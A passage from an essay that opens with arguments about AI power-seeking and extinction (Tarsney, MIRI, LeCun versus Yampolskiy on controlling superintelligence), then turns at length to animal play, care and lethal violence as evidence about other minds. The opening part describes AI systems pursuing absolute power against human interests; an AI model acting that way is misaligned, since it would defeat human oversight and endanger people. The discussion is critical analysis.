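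The prediction becomes firmer when an agent can approach absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better, whatever the agent wants. Whether it would risk trying for that power depends on what it already has. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that expects 0.95 from leaving things as they are should try only if its chance of success is above 95 percent, while one that expects 0.2 should try at anything above 20 percent. A machine that is content, or that faces rivals able to stop it, therefore has much less reason to try than a frustrated machine with no such rivals.

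Tarsney also points out that power need not come at anyone's expense. If everyone in a group of friends accepts whatever pizza toppings anyone suggests, each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. He assumes random goals only to represent our ignorance of what AI systems will want, and he leaves open whether real systems will have goals that make them dangerous.

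### Extinction as the expected outcome

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, goes much further. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and so can't choose what goals those systems end up with.

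MIRI's argument has four steps, none of which requires AI to be hostile. They are that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such an AI with the wrong goals would be lethal. To support the first step, MIRI notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that within about a year, AI went from never beating a professional at the board game Go to never losing to one.

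The conclusion is only as probable as all four steps being true together. If each step had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 66 percent. At 70 percent each, it would be about 24 percent, which is still alarming but no longer the expected outcome. Gallow and Thorstad mainly dispute the last two steps. A goal can be slightly wrong without being deadly. Thorstad's example is a machine that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea. MIRI needs to show that the errors would be large, or that a very powerful machine would turn even small errors into disasters.

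LeCun also rejects MIRI's conclusion, but more because of how he expects AI to develop than because of what he expects machines to want. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments from a popular interview podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence indefinitely is impossible. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects gradual progress, with countermeasures developing alongside each new threat. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and compares keeping them safe to going a century without a single bug in the most complex software ever written.

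Their disagreement affects how we should understand Bengio's 99.9 percent. If developers have to solve the problem only once, that figure leaves a risk of one in a thousand. If safeguards instead have a 99.9 percent chance of holding each year, and the years are independent, the chance that they hold for a century is only about 90 percent. LeCun would answer that engineers learn from failures, so the yearly risk should fall. But that requires people to survive the early failures and be able to correct them.

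## What play and affection in animals show about other minds

Bostrom's sand-counting machine would have no reason to play unless playing helped it count. Animals do play, and some comfort or help one another. This would be hard to explain if nonhuman minds cared only about food, safety and power. But it is evidence that other minds are friendly only if animals that play or care are less hostile than the rest, and that still has to be shown.

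Play makes a good test because it has no obvious benefit. An otter gets no food from juggling a stone. *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* notes that play can use a lot of energy and may make injury more likely, so natural selection should preserve it only if its benefits are larger. Biologists still disagree about what those benefits are. Most clear examples of play come from mammals and birds, and Discover reports that scientists thought invertebrates weren't sophisticated enough to play. If an insect or an octopus plays, at least one activity that we associate with enjoyment doesn't require a brain like ours.

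### Bees that roll balls

For decades, scientists recognized play by whether an animal seemed to be having fun, which made it easy to read their own feelings into it. In 2005 the psychologist Gordon Burghardt set out five criteria that a behavior must meet to count as play:

1. It has no full, immediate use where it occurs, such as getting food, a mate or shelter.
2. It is voluntary, spontaneous or rewarding in itself.
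3. It differs in form from the useful behavior it resembles.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid way.
5. The animal starts it when relaxed.

Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, tested bumblebees against all five criteria for play. They connected a nest to an arena with a clear path to sugar water and pollen. They put nine wooden balls that could roll on one side of the path and nine fixed to the floor on the other. The bees had access for three hours a day over 18 days, and 45 of them rolled balls a total of 910 times, including one bee that did so 117 times. Each time, the bee climbed onto a ball, held it with its legs and turned it.

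The rolling had no obvious use. Bees kept leaving the path to roll balls after they had found the food, and none of them bit a ball or put out its tongue to taste one. They didn't seem to be clearing rubbish either, since they rolled balls in all directions, including towards the path. Galpayage Dona and colleagues also considered whether the males were trying to mate with the balls. Males rolled balls 330 times without making any mating movements, and all 16 mating attempts in the arena were with female bees.

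To find out whether rolling was rewarding in itself, the team trained another 42 bees. For two days, the bees reached their food through a chamber that the researchers switched between blue and yellow every 20 minutes. Only one color contained balls. Each bee then chose between a blue and a yellow chamber, both empty, with barriers blocking its view inside. Bees tended to choose the color where they had found balls, despite a general preference for yellow. If the balls had made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 3 times in 100, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

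Bees don't rotate flowers when they feed from them. They also get faster at handling flowers with practice, but the bees in the experiment did not get faster at rolling balls. Their rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds, whereas a caged bear that paces under stress takes the same steps each time. The bees also seemed relaxed, since they had all the food they wanted, nobody handled them during the experiment, and they did not buzz defensively.

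This last criterion is the hardest to check, because we can only guess whether a bee is relaxed. Galpayage Dona and colleagues admit that captive bees may roll balls because they have too little else to do, and they recommend looking for similar behavior in the wild. But the bees also resembled mammals in how their ball rolling varied with age. In many mammals, play increases and then declines while the animal is young. The bees rolled balls most when they were three to seven days old. In a separate experiment, bees that were at most three days old at the start averaged 11 rolls, compared with 4 for bees that were at least ten days old.

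Galpayage Dona and colleagues think the rolling gives bees some kind of pleasure. The colored chambers show that rolling is a reward, in the sense that bees return to where they did it, but this doesn't establish that they enjoy it. DQN, the Atari program, also learned to repeat whatever raised its score, and few people conclude that it enjoys anything. The case for feeling in bees is somewhat stronger because it rests on more than one behavior. According to *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, bees respond more positively to an ambiguous signal after an unexpected treat and more warily after a simulated attack. Moods affect people in much the same way.

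### Play with more than one origin

In *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025) gave flies access to a small spinning carousel. Some flies avoided it, but others went back repeatedly and stayed for a long time, although it offered them nothing except being spun around. Bees have to learn to handle flowers, so rolling balls could be useful practice for them, but that explanation doesn't work for flies riding a carousel.

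The flies that seemed to play on the carousel rarely got on by accident. Leipzig University (2025) explains that the glass dome over the flies was too low for them to fly onto it, and that the researchers could tell a deliberate walk from an uncoordinated jump. Triphan and colleagues suggest that being moved by an outside force helps an animal learn which sensations come from its own movements. This is still a hypothesis, but they say researchers can now test it in flies.

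The finding also doesn't mean that flies like every toy. Harvard University's *Fruit Flies Can Be Guided to Interact With a Ball* lists a 2025 experiment in which flies learned to prefer balls that did not move, whereas the bees preferred moving ones.

Octopuses are more informative about minds in general because their brains differ so much from ours. In the 1990s Roland Anderson of the Seattle Aquarium gave an octopus a sealed pill bottle filled with water. Literary Hub's *“She’s Bouncing the Ball!”* recounts how he and the psychologist Jennifer Mather then tested eight giant Pacific octopuses. At first the animals explored the bottles. After several trials, two began shooting jets of water at a bottle, sending it across the tank to where the current carried it back. suuzpecks (2021), a blog that quotes Mather, compares this to the way children move from asking what a new object does to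 asking what they can do with it.

In *When do octopuses play?*, Kuba, Byrne and colleagues (2006) tested 14 common octopuses, seven adults and seven younger animals. On seven consecutive days they offered each animal two Lego objects and two kinds of food. Nine of the 14 did something playlike with the Lego, compared with only two of the eight animals described above. They did so mostly between the third and sixth days, which fits Mather's idea that exploration comes first. Hungry octopuses were no less playful than well-fed ones. Age made no significant difference either, unlike in the bees.

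The evidence is still thin. In their 2014 review, *Learning from play in octopus*, Kuba, Gutnick and Burghardt knew of only four papers on exploration and play, covering two species. They also pointed out that so little is known about normal octopus behavior that it is hard to call any behavior an exaggerated version of it. This makes Burghardt's requirement about form difficult to apply to octopuses.

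If these animals do play, however, they probably did not inherit the habit from an ancestor they share with us. Kuba and colleagues consider a common origin for play in vertebrates and octopuses highly unlikely, because the last common ancestor might not have had the mental capacity for it. By Powell's standard, this is better evidence about aliens than anything we could learn from another mammal. It suggests play may evolve wherever animals have flexible behavior and time to spare, but two cases are too few to tell how common play would be elsewhere.

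### Games with people

The evidence that animals enjoy play is best in mammals, because researchers can compare what happens in their brains with what happens in ours.

In 2016 Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht, neuroscientists in Berlin, tickled rats on the back and belly. The rats jumped about, chased the experimenter's hand and made calls too high for people to hear, which rats also make in other pleasant situations. Neurons in the brain area that registers touch on the body fired during tickling, and also while a rat chased the hand without being touched. When the researchers stimulated this area electrically, the rats called without being tickled. Tickling produced fewer calls and less activity in these neurons when the rats were on a raised platform under bright lights, which they find frightening. This fits Burghardt's requirement that a playing animal be relaxed. *Oxytocin facilitates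 human touch-induced play behavior in rats* (Hayashi, Tateishi and colleagues, 2025) links this kind of play to oxytocin, a hormone that also has a role in social bonds.

Brecht's laboratory later taught rats to play hide-and-seek, in an experiment that Annika Reinhold and colleagues published in 2019. Each round began with a rat in a box in a room full of hiding places. The rat had to find the researcher if she closed the box and hid, and had to hide if she left the box open and stayed beside it. All six rats learned to seek, and five also learned to hide. The researchers rewarded them with tickling and rough-and-tumble play, and never with food.

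The rats' behavior is hard to explain as just working for a tickle, the way other rats work for pellets. When the researcher found them, they often ran off and hid again, which delayed the tickling. They also preferred opaque hiding places to transparent ones and kept quiet while hiding. None of this proves that they understood the game as a child does.

Pretending seems to require more than chasing or hiding, because the player has to keep track of something that isn't there. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) adapted a test psychologists had used with children at pretend tea parties. Kanzi had learned to communicate with people through symbols. *A bonobo tracks imaginary juice* describes how a researcher tipped an empty pitcher over two empty cups, pretended to pour one cup back into the pitcher, and asked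 Kanzi where the juice was. He tended to point to the cup that would still have held juice if the juice had been real.

Kanzi might have believed the cup really contained juice, so the researchers gave him a choice between real and pretend juice. He usually chose the real juice. Bastos worried the first result had been a fluke, so she repeated the procedure with an imaginary grape. According to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, he located it correctly in 68.9 percent of trials, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing.

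Bastos and Krupenye conclude that at least one ape raised among people, the bonobo Kanzi, could represent pretend objects, and that this ability probably goes back to the common ancestor of bonobos and humans, six to nine million years ago. One ape is weak evidence for that ancestry, because Kanzi's unusual upbringing could have produced an ability that wild bonobos lack. In these tests, he followed other people's pretending but did not start any of his own. The psychologist Paul Harris told Live Science that it would be a big leap to compare this with a two-year-old who drinks from empty cups. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that Kanzi died in March 2025, so only tests with other apes can settle the matter.

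### Care for companions in trouble

Affection is harder to study than play because an animal may help another for its own benefit. In 2016 James Burkett, Larry Young and colleagues published an experiment with prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. They separated two voles that lived together, gave one of them mild electric shocks, and reunited them. The other vole had not seen the shocks, but it groomed its companion more than it did after a separation without shocks. Prairie voles did not do this for strangers, and meadow voles, close relatives that don't form lasting pairs, did not do it at all. When the team blocked oxytocin in one brain region, the extra grooming stopped.

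The groomer's stress hormones also rose to match its companion's. This suggests a less generous explanation, that the vole is upset by its companion's fear and grooms to calm itself. Voles ignored distressed strangers, which counts somewhat against this explanation, though a stranger's fear may be less upsetting. Both explanations could be true, just as a father may pick up a crying baby both to comfort it and to stop the noise.

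Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern's 2020 study of African grey parrots avoids this problem, because the birds were not in distress. The parrots had learned to trade metal tokens for food by passing them to a person through a hatch. The researchers then placed two birds side by side with an opening between them. One had tokens but a closed hatch, and the other had an open hatch but no tokens. Seven of the eight parrots passed a token to their neighbor on the first trial, although only the neighbor could trade it for food.

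The parrots passed fewer tokens when the neighbor's hatch was also closed, so they seem to have considered whether the token would be useful, and not to have passed them just because they liked to. They might also have expected a favor in return. The researchers later swapped the birds' roles, and parrots that had received more tokens tended to give more. But on the first trial, the parrots had no experience of the swap. Blue-headed macaws in the same situation passed hardly any tokens, so we can't assume that clever birds in general are helpful.

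In 2025 several laboratories reported that mice respond to unconscious companions with behavior that resembles first aid. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, placed mice with a companion that was unconscious or dead. The mice first sniffed and groomed it. If it remained still for long enough, they bit its mouth or tongue and pulled the tongue out, stopping when it began to move again. Smithsonian Magazine's *Lab mice appear to offer first aid care to their unconscious companions* reports that they pulled the tongue in more than half of cases. When the researchers had put a harmless object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the pulling removed it 80 percent of the time. The biting and pulling also opened the airway, and the unconscious mice woke up sooner.

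Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, found the same tongue-pulling. Pinching an unconscious mouse's tongue woke it sooner, but pinching its paw or back did not. They identified a nerve pathway from the tongue to a part of the brain that controls wakefulness, and when they blocked this pathway, tongue-pulling no longer woke the mouse sooner.

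The two teams disagree about which mice get this treatment. Sun and colleagues found that mice also did it to dead companions, whereas Cao and colleagues saw it only with living ones. In Cao and colleagues' study, males treated strangers and cagemates alike, while females did less for strangers. Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation* reports nearly the reverse from the other laboratory, where mice favored companions they knew but females sometimes helped strangers too. So the behavior seems well established, but it is too early to say that mice do it only for those they know.

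The mice's intention is also unclear. The neurobiologist Peggy Mason told Scientific American that she accepts that the mice behave this way but thinks they are investigating, not rescuing. Arakawa (2025) found a more specific problem with Sun and colleagues' comparison in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*.

| Companion | Position | Mouth- and tongue-pulling |
|---|---|---|
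| Unconscious | On its back | Frequent |
| Dead | On its back | Frequent |
| Asleep | On its belly | Rare |
| Active | Standing or moving | Rare |

Every companion that received the treatment was lying on its back, a position that mice seldom take. Arakawa suggests that an exposed, open mouth is enough to prompt grooming, and that the groomer ends up pulling out the tongue when the other mouse doesn't resist. The obvious control would be an unconscious mouse on its belly. It would count against Arakawa's explanation if other mice rolled it over and pulled its tongue, and against the rescue explanation if they ignored it.

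Even if Arakawa is right, the unconscious mice still wake up sooner. Huizhong Tao, one of Sun's co-authors, acknowledges that the behavior may be an inborn impulse that evolved because it helps animals survive, and she told Michigan Public (2025) that these mice had never met an unconscious mouse before. A mouse could therefore help a companion because such behavior benefited its ancestors' companions, without any idea of saving a life.

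The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Mice Display Altruistic Rescue Behavior* (2025) describes another study, in which mice near an unconscious companion showed signs of stress. Grooming and licking the companion helped it recover but also reduced their own stress, which leaves the same ambiguity as with the voles.

### Two ways to misread an animal

Calling a mouse's tongue-pulling "first aid" may be anthropomorphism, the attribution of human thoughts to animals, which most scientists learn to avoid. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought many of them had overcorrected, and coined "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to see humanlike traits in animals that may have them. He was thinking of colleagues who would call a chimpanzee's kiss "mouth-to-mouth contact".

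De Waal argued that if two closely related species do the same thing in the same circumstances, the simplest explanation is that similar mental processes lie behind it. Otherwise we need one explanation for the human and a different one for the chimpanzee, plus an account of why evolution replaced one with the other. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how closely the species are related. It works well for Kanzi and reasonably well for rats. It gives little support to the claim that an octopus enjoys Lego, because octopuses are such distant relatives of ours, and it would give none to similar claims about an alien or a machine.

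In many of these cases, researchers can agree on what animals do before they agree on what the animals feel. They can agree, for example, that voles comfort one another. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* distinguishes empathy, which includes knowing that the distress is someone else's, from emotional contagion, in which one animal's fear sets off fear in another. The review finds good evidence of contagion in rodents and recommends staying agnostic about empathy. It calls an action "prosocial" if it benefits another animal, whatever the motive.

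Good controls can do more than careful wording to show why an animal acts as it does. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that rats would open a tube to free a trapped cagemate, which looked like empathy, though the rats might have wanted company. *Helping-Like Behaviour in Mice Towards Conspecifics Constrained Inside Tubes* describes similar behavior in mice and discusses both explanations. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* attributed apparent rescues to the mice's interest in the tube itself. That is evidence against a generous interpretation, but controls can also support one. Closing the neighbor's hatch strengthened the case that the parrots were helping, because it removed the point of helping and left almost everything else the same.

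Each rival explanation needs its own control, whether or not it flatters the animal. Arakawa makes a related point about consistency. Mice often attack one another over territory, and under stress they sometimes eat their own kind. If we say that a mouse pulls out a companion's tongue to save the companion's life, we should be ready to say that a mouse that eats another intends murder. People can also make the mistake of seeing only hostile motives. A cat that bats a wounded mouse about looks cruel, but the mouse can bite, and the cat may be tiring it out before moving in to kill it.

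### Playful predators and selective care

The evidence shows that some nonhuman animals play and some care for others. Rats are a clear example of play, even if we reject the evidence for play in insects and octopuses, and grey parrots are probably the best example of care. These behaviors therefore don't depend on anything uniquely human.

Play does not show that an animal is harmless. Otters, cats and octopuses all play, and all are predators. Play can even be practice for killing. *Are These Cats Playing?* notes that the first comprehensive book on animal play listed hunting play and fighting play among its nine categories. Predation isn't hostility, so these examples do not show that playful animals are hostile. Young paper wasps are a more worrying example. Galpayage Dona and colleagues mention that the young wasps' playlike fights resemble the contests in which adults establish dominance.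 If play trains an animal for whatever its life requires, it should be as common in species whose members dominate one another as in species whose members don't.

Animals that play together have to hold back, because a partner that gets hurt will stop playing. *Social object play between captive bottlenose and Risso's dolphins* describes such games between two species, so this restraint can extend beyond an animal's own kind. However, an animal that holds back in a game may not do so in a contest over food or mates.

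An animal's play may reveal little about how it treats others. Octopuses live mostly alone, and the ones that shot water at a bottle or handled Lego were playing by themselves. Solitary play can show that a creature has interests beyond eating and mating, and perhaps that it can be bored. A solitary, intelligent alien might likewise enjoy puzzles without caring about us at all.

Care seems more relevant to hostility, but it is often selective. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained one reason in 1964. Natural selection tends to favor helping a relative when

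r × b > c

where c is what the helper loses in offspring, b is what the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related. Full siblings have an r of 1/2, so a sacrifice that costs one offspring pays off if a sibling gains more than two. For cousins, with an r of 1/8, the gain must be more than eight. For unrelated strangers r is zero, and no gain is large enough. Help for strangers therefore needs another explanation, such as the chance of a return favor. This may be why the voles comforted only those they knew, although animals can also become attached to unrelated companions, as the parrots apparently did.

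Animals that care for their own group can also attack outsiders. After a male prairie vole mates, he becomes attached to his partner and starts to attack strangers. In 1993, James Winslow and colleagues found that blocking the hormone vasopressin prevented both changes. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, found that the same hormone also drives mice to groom cagemates in pain and lick their injuries.

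The mice and parrots are therefore evidence against the view that all nonhuman minds are indifferent to one another. Whether such minds are hostile depends more on how they treat rivals and strangers when they could gain from hurting them.

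## Whether intelligence and violence go together in humans and other animals

Killing is the easiest kind of violence to compare across species because observers rarely disagree about whether an animal has died, though they may disagree about whether a bite was playful. The evidence does not fit well with either of the patterns we would expect if intelligence made animals violent: that the most intelligent species kill their own kind most often, and that closely related species of similar intelligence kill at similar rates.

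### Deaths from a mammal's own kind

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, gathered records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. For each species, they calculated the percentage of deaths caused by members of the same species. They counted infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups, as well as war, murder and execution in humans. They did not count killings of other species, such as a lion killing a zebra.

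Almost 40 percent of the species had at least one recorded killing of this kind. Such killings accounted for an average of 0.30 percent of deaths across all species, after correcting for similarities between closely related species. They were uncommon among bats, whales and rabbits but frequent among primates. They were also more common in species that live in groups or defend territories.

The team then predicted the human figure from those of other mammals, giving more weight to our closer relatives. They used the same method to estimate how violent our distant ancestors were.

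| Species or ancestor | Estimated share of deaths caused by its own kind |
|---|---|
| Average mammal | 0.30 percent |
| Ancestors around the origin of primates | 2.3 percent |
| Common ancestor of the apes | 1.8 percent |
| Humans, as predicted from their relatives | 2.0 percent |

The predicted level of violence for humans is nearly seven times the mammal average, but the estimate for our ancestors around the origin of primates is just as high, though their brains were far smaller than ours. If these figures are right, our lineage became unusually violent long before it became unusually intelligent.

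Gómez and colleagues compared the prediction with records from about 600 human populations. Prehistoric bands and tribes were close to the predicted 2 percent. Most later periods were more violent than predicted, until violence fell sharply in the last 500 years. States were below the prediction, while chiefdoms were above it. Present-day bands and tribes were also above it, perhaps because researchers have better records of their deaths, or because these groups now live more densely or have had contact with violent colonial societies.

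The species at the top of the ranking was not a primate. Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016) reports that other meerkats cause more than 19 percent of meerkat deaths. Gómez told Pacific Standard, in *The Nature of Human Violence*, that he was struck by the high levels in rhinos, ground squirrels, marmots and horses. Few people would call a marmot cleverer than a whale, yet whales seem to kill one another much less. (Killings at sea are also harder to see.)

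### Weak points in the data

The share of deaths caused by a species' own members depends on how many animals die of other causes, as well as on the risk of being killed by another member. Suppose that in each of two species, an animal has a 1 percent chance per year of being killed by its own kind. In the first species, predators, hunger and disease kill another 49 percent each year, so its own kind causes 1 death in 50. In the second, everything else kills only 4 percent, so its own kind causes 1 death in 5. The second species looks ten times as violent, although its members are no more dangerous to one another. Apes live long and have few predators, so this effect could make them look more violent than mice.

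The human data are also uneven. Many fatal wounds leave no mark on the bones, so counts from skeletons could be too low. Gómez and colleagues found no such undercount in periods that have both skeletons and official statistics, but those periods are recent, so the result may not hold for the Stone Age. They also warn that violence varied widely within every period.

Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, object to adding different kinds of killing together because each may bring different benefits. A male that kills an infant may get to mate with its mother sooner, while a group that kills a neighbor may gain territory. They therefore recorded five types of aggression separately in 100 species of group-living primates, including humans. Species that kill adults of other groups also tended to kill adults in their own group and to kill infants. But everyday aggression, such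 as chases and minor bites, was only weakly linked to killing.

For killings, they recorded only whether a species had any known case, so one case counted as much as a hundred, and closely watched species were more likely to qualify. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge how dangerous an animal is by how often it quarrels. Our two closest living relatives are a good example.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

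Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally close relatives of humans, and their brains are similar in size. Both live in large communities that split into smaller parties during the day.

Some researchers had suggested that chimpanzees kill one another only because people have fed them or damaged their forests. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, tested this idea with records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which observers saw 58 and inferred or suspected the rest, and only one suspected killing by bonobos. If bonobos killed at the same rate per community as chimpanzees, the four bonobo communities would have had about 34 killings (152/18 × 4), though this estimate ignores differences in how long researchers watched each community.

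Two thirds of the chimpanzee killings were attacks on other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim eight to one. The rate of killing was unrelated to the measures of human disturbance. *chimpanzee violence explained*, a reply published in *ProSocial World*, disputes this because each population has its own history of poaching, crop raiding and habitat loss. That is a reasonable objection to summary measures, but it doesn't explain why killing is widespread among chimpanzees and rare among bonobos.

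Chimpanzees also vary in how often they kill. According to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, killings between groups are more frequent in eastern populations than in western ones. Killing usually increases with the number of adult males and population density, yet the chimpanzees of Taï, in Ivory Coast, rarely killed even when their numbers were higher. Chimpanzees kill outside rich forest too. Drummond-Clarke, Fryns and colleagues (2023), in *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees*, describe a lethal attack in the dry, open Issa Valley in Tanzania.

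Male bonobos do behave aggressively, however. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania. Observers followed one male at a time and recorded every aggressive act he committed or received.

| Measure | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
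|---|---|---|
| Hours of observation | 2,047 | 7,309 |
| Aggressive acts per hour (median) | 0.24 | 0.085 |
| Acts with physical contact per hour (median) | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Share of the male's own attacks that he made with male allies | 1.0 percent | 13.2 percent |
| Share of his own attacks that he aimed at females | 8 percent | 52 percent |

The bonobos were involved in aggression about three times as often, both overall and counting only physical contact. In both species, males that made more physical attacks also mated more.

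Mouginot and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees fight less often because their fights are more dangerous. An opponent may call on allies, and a male who injures a groupmate loses someone who could help defend the territory. The researchers compare this to the hawk-dove game, a standard model in biology in which two animals want something worth v. A hawk fights for it, a dove gives way, and the loser of a fight between two hawks suffers harm c. If c is greater than v, the share of hawks settles at v/c, so fights can be rare because they are so harmful. With v = 2 and c = 4, half the animals are hawks and a quarter of contests are fights. If c rises to 20, a tenth are hawks and 1 contest in 100 is a fight.

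Two study sites can't represent two species. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) mentions another field study with the opposite result, in which chimpanzee males in Uganda showed more contact aggression than bonobo males at Wamba. The paper's own study of 189 apes in 22 zoo groups found no overall difference in aggression between the species. Chimpanzee males were more aggressive than chimpanzee females, while bonobo females attacked males more than chimpanzee females did. Groups of the same species also differed widely.

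The zoo study couldn't measure raiding, because zoo groups have no neighbors to raid. In the wild, bonobos from different communities may stay together for days, grooming and cooperating, and researchers have not confirmed any case of one bonobo killing another. Brian Hare, who helped develop the theory that bonobos evolved to be less aggressive, told The New York Times (2024) that parts of the theory need refinement, but added, "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." Because the two species are similarly intelligent, intelligence can't explain this large difference in killing.

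### The split at Ngogo

The largest known chimpanzee community lives at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park. Between 1998 and 2008, its members killed at least 21 chimpanzees from neighboring groups and took over some of their land, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*.

The Ngogo chimpanzees seem to have benefited from killing neighbors and expanding their territory. Arizona State University's *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* (2025) reports that Ngogo females had 15 babies in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. An infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41 to 8 percent. If these risks applied to all the births, about 9 infants would have survived from the earlier period and 34 from the later one. The figures compare only one community before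 and after, so several good fruit years could account for some of the change. But they show how natural selection could favor killing neighbors without any species-wide taste for cruelty.

*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 years of observations to describe how the community, once cohesive, had become polarized by 2015 and had split into two groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, members of one group attacked the other 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The attackers came from the smaller group, which had 83 members at the time of the split compared with 107 in the other, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). Attacks continued in 2025 and 2026.

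Nobody knows exactly why the community split. The males' dominance hierarchy changed in 2015, and several adult males who may have linked the two halves had died the year before. Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee communities split permanently only about once in 500 years. The only earlier report of a permanent split came from Gombe in the 1970s, where, unlike at Ngogo, researchers had been feeding the chimpanzees.

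These chimpanzees killed animals they had lived with for years, so they were not simply reacting to strangers. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, cautions against calling the conflict a civil war, but he thinks it challenges the idea that human wars come mainly from cultural differences such as religion or ethnicity, since chimpanzees have neither. Organized killing can therefore occur without such differences, but they may still matter a great deal in humans, who can use a flag or a creed to identify enemies they have never met.

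Of all the animal behavior described so far, this comes closest to hostility in the strict sense, because the attacks went on for years and had little to do with getting food at the time. But the males' hostility towards particular animals depended on their relationships. The same males had earlier embraced each other and faced outsiders together, and they became enemies only when those relationships broke down.

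### Reactive and proactive aggression

Richard Wrangham, a primatologist at Harvard, divides aggression into two types. Reactive aggression is an immediate, usually angry response to a threat or frustration, meant to get rid of whatever provoked it, such as when a man punches someone for insulting him in a bar. Proactive aggression is planned and has a goal, as when a gang waits outside a rival's house. Wrangham argues that humans are low in reactive aggression and high in proactive aggression.

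Some of his evidence comes from a 2006 study with Michael Wilson and Martin Muller, which found similar average rates of lethal violence in chimpanzees and human subsistence societies. But nonlethal attacks were between a hundred and a thousand times as frequent in two chimpanzee populations as in one population of recently settled hunter-gatherers. A person can sit on a crowded bus with dozens of strangers and expect to arrive unhurt, while a busload of chimpanzees would be very unlikely to do the same. The figures for nonlethal attacks come from only three populations, and the researchers called them preliminary.

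*Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) proposes that humans became less prone to angry violence because they were capable of planned violence. People can agree in advance to kill a particular person and choose a moment when he can't fight back, such as when he is asleep. Wrangham believes that no other vertebrate does this. If groups kept executing their most violent members, each generation would have inherited a slightly weaker tendency towards angry violence. Wrangham calls the result self-domestication and thinks it began at least 300,000 years ago, or about 12,000 generations.

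The theory is ingenious, but fossils can't show whether executions caused the change. They might show that faces became smaller, which also happened in many domesticated animals, but other pressures could have had the same effect. For example, women may have preferred calmer partners, or calmer parents may have raised more children.

Bonobos are also a problem for the self-domestication hypothesis. Hare and Wrangham proposed that bonobos too domesticated themselves, because females resisted aggressive males. That fits male bonobos' low aggression towards females, but not their frequent attacks on one another at Kokolopori. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that most aggression within groups may be reactive and that killings may be proactive. If so, bonobos show a lot of reactive aggression but very little proactive aggression, roughly the reverse of how Wrangham describes humans. This counts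 against a single process of taming, but it supports his view that the two types can evolve separately.

Other psychologists doubt the distinction. Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued in 2001 that many acts belong to both types. For example, a man may brood over an insult for a week, buy a gun and then shoot in a rage. People who often show one type of aggression also tend to show the other. Wrangham can accept mixed cases as long as the underlying processes differ, and he relies partly on brain research to argue that they do.

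The distinction is useful for thinking about other minds because proactive violence needs foresight. Clayton's jays could plan for breakfast, which takes some of the same abilities as planning an ambush. Greater intelligence should therefore make planned violence more effective, though an animal still needs a reason to attack.

### Hunting and anger in the brain

In 1962 Marvin Wasman and John Flynn placed electrodes in cats' hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Stimulating some sites made a cat hiss, raise its fur and strike at a rat with its claws, as if it were facing an enemy. Stimulating other sites made a cat stalk the rat quietly and bite it, as if it were hunting for food.

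Researchers can now switch on particular groups of neurons with light. In 2011 Dayu Lin and colleagues did this in one part of the hypothalamus in male mice, which then attacked other males, females and an inflated glove. In 2017 Wenfei Han and colleagues activated neurons in a different region, the central amygdala, and the mice chased and bit crickets and small objects but did not attack other mice.

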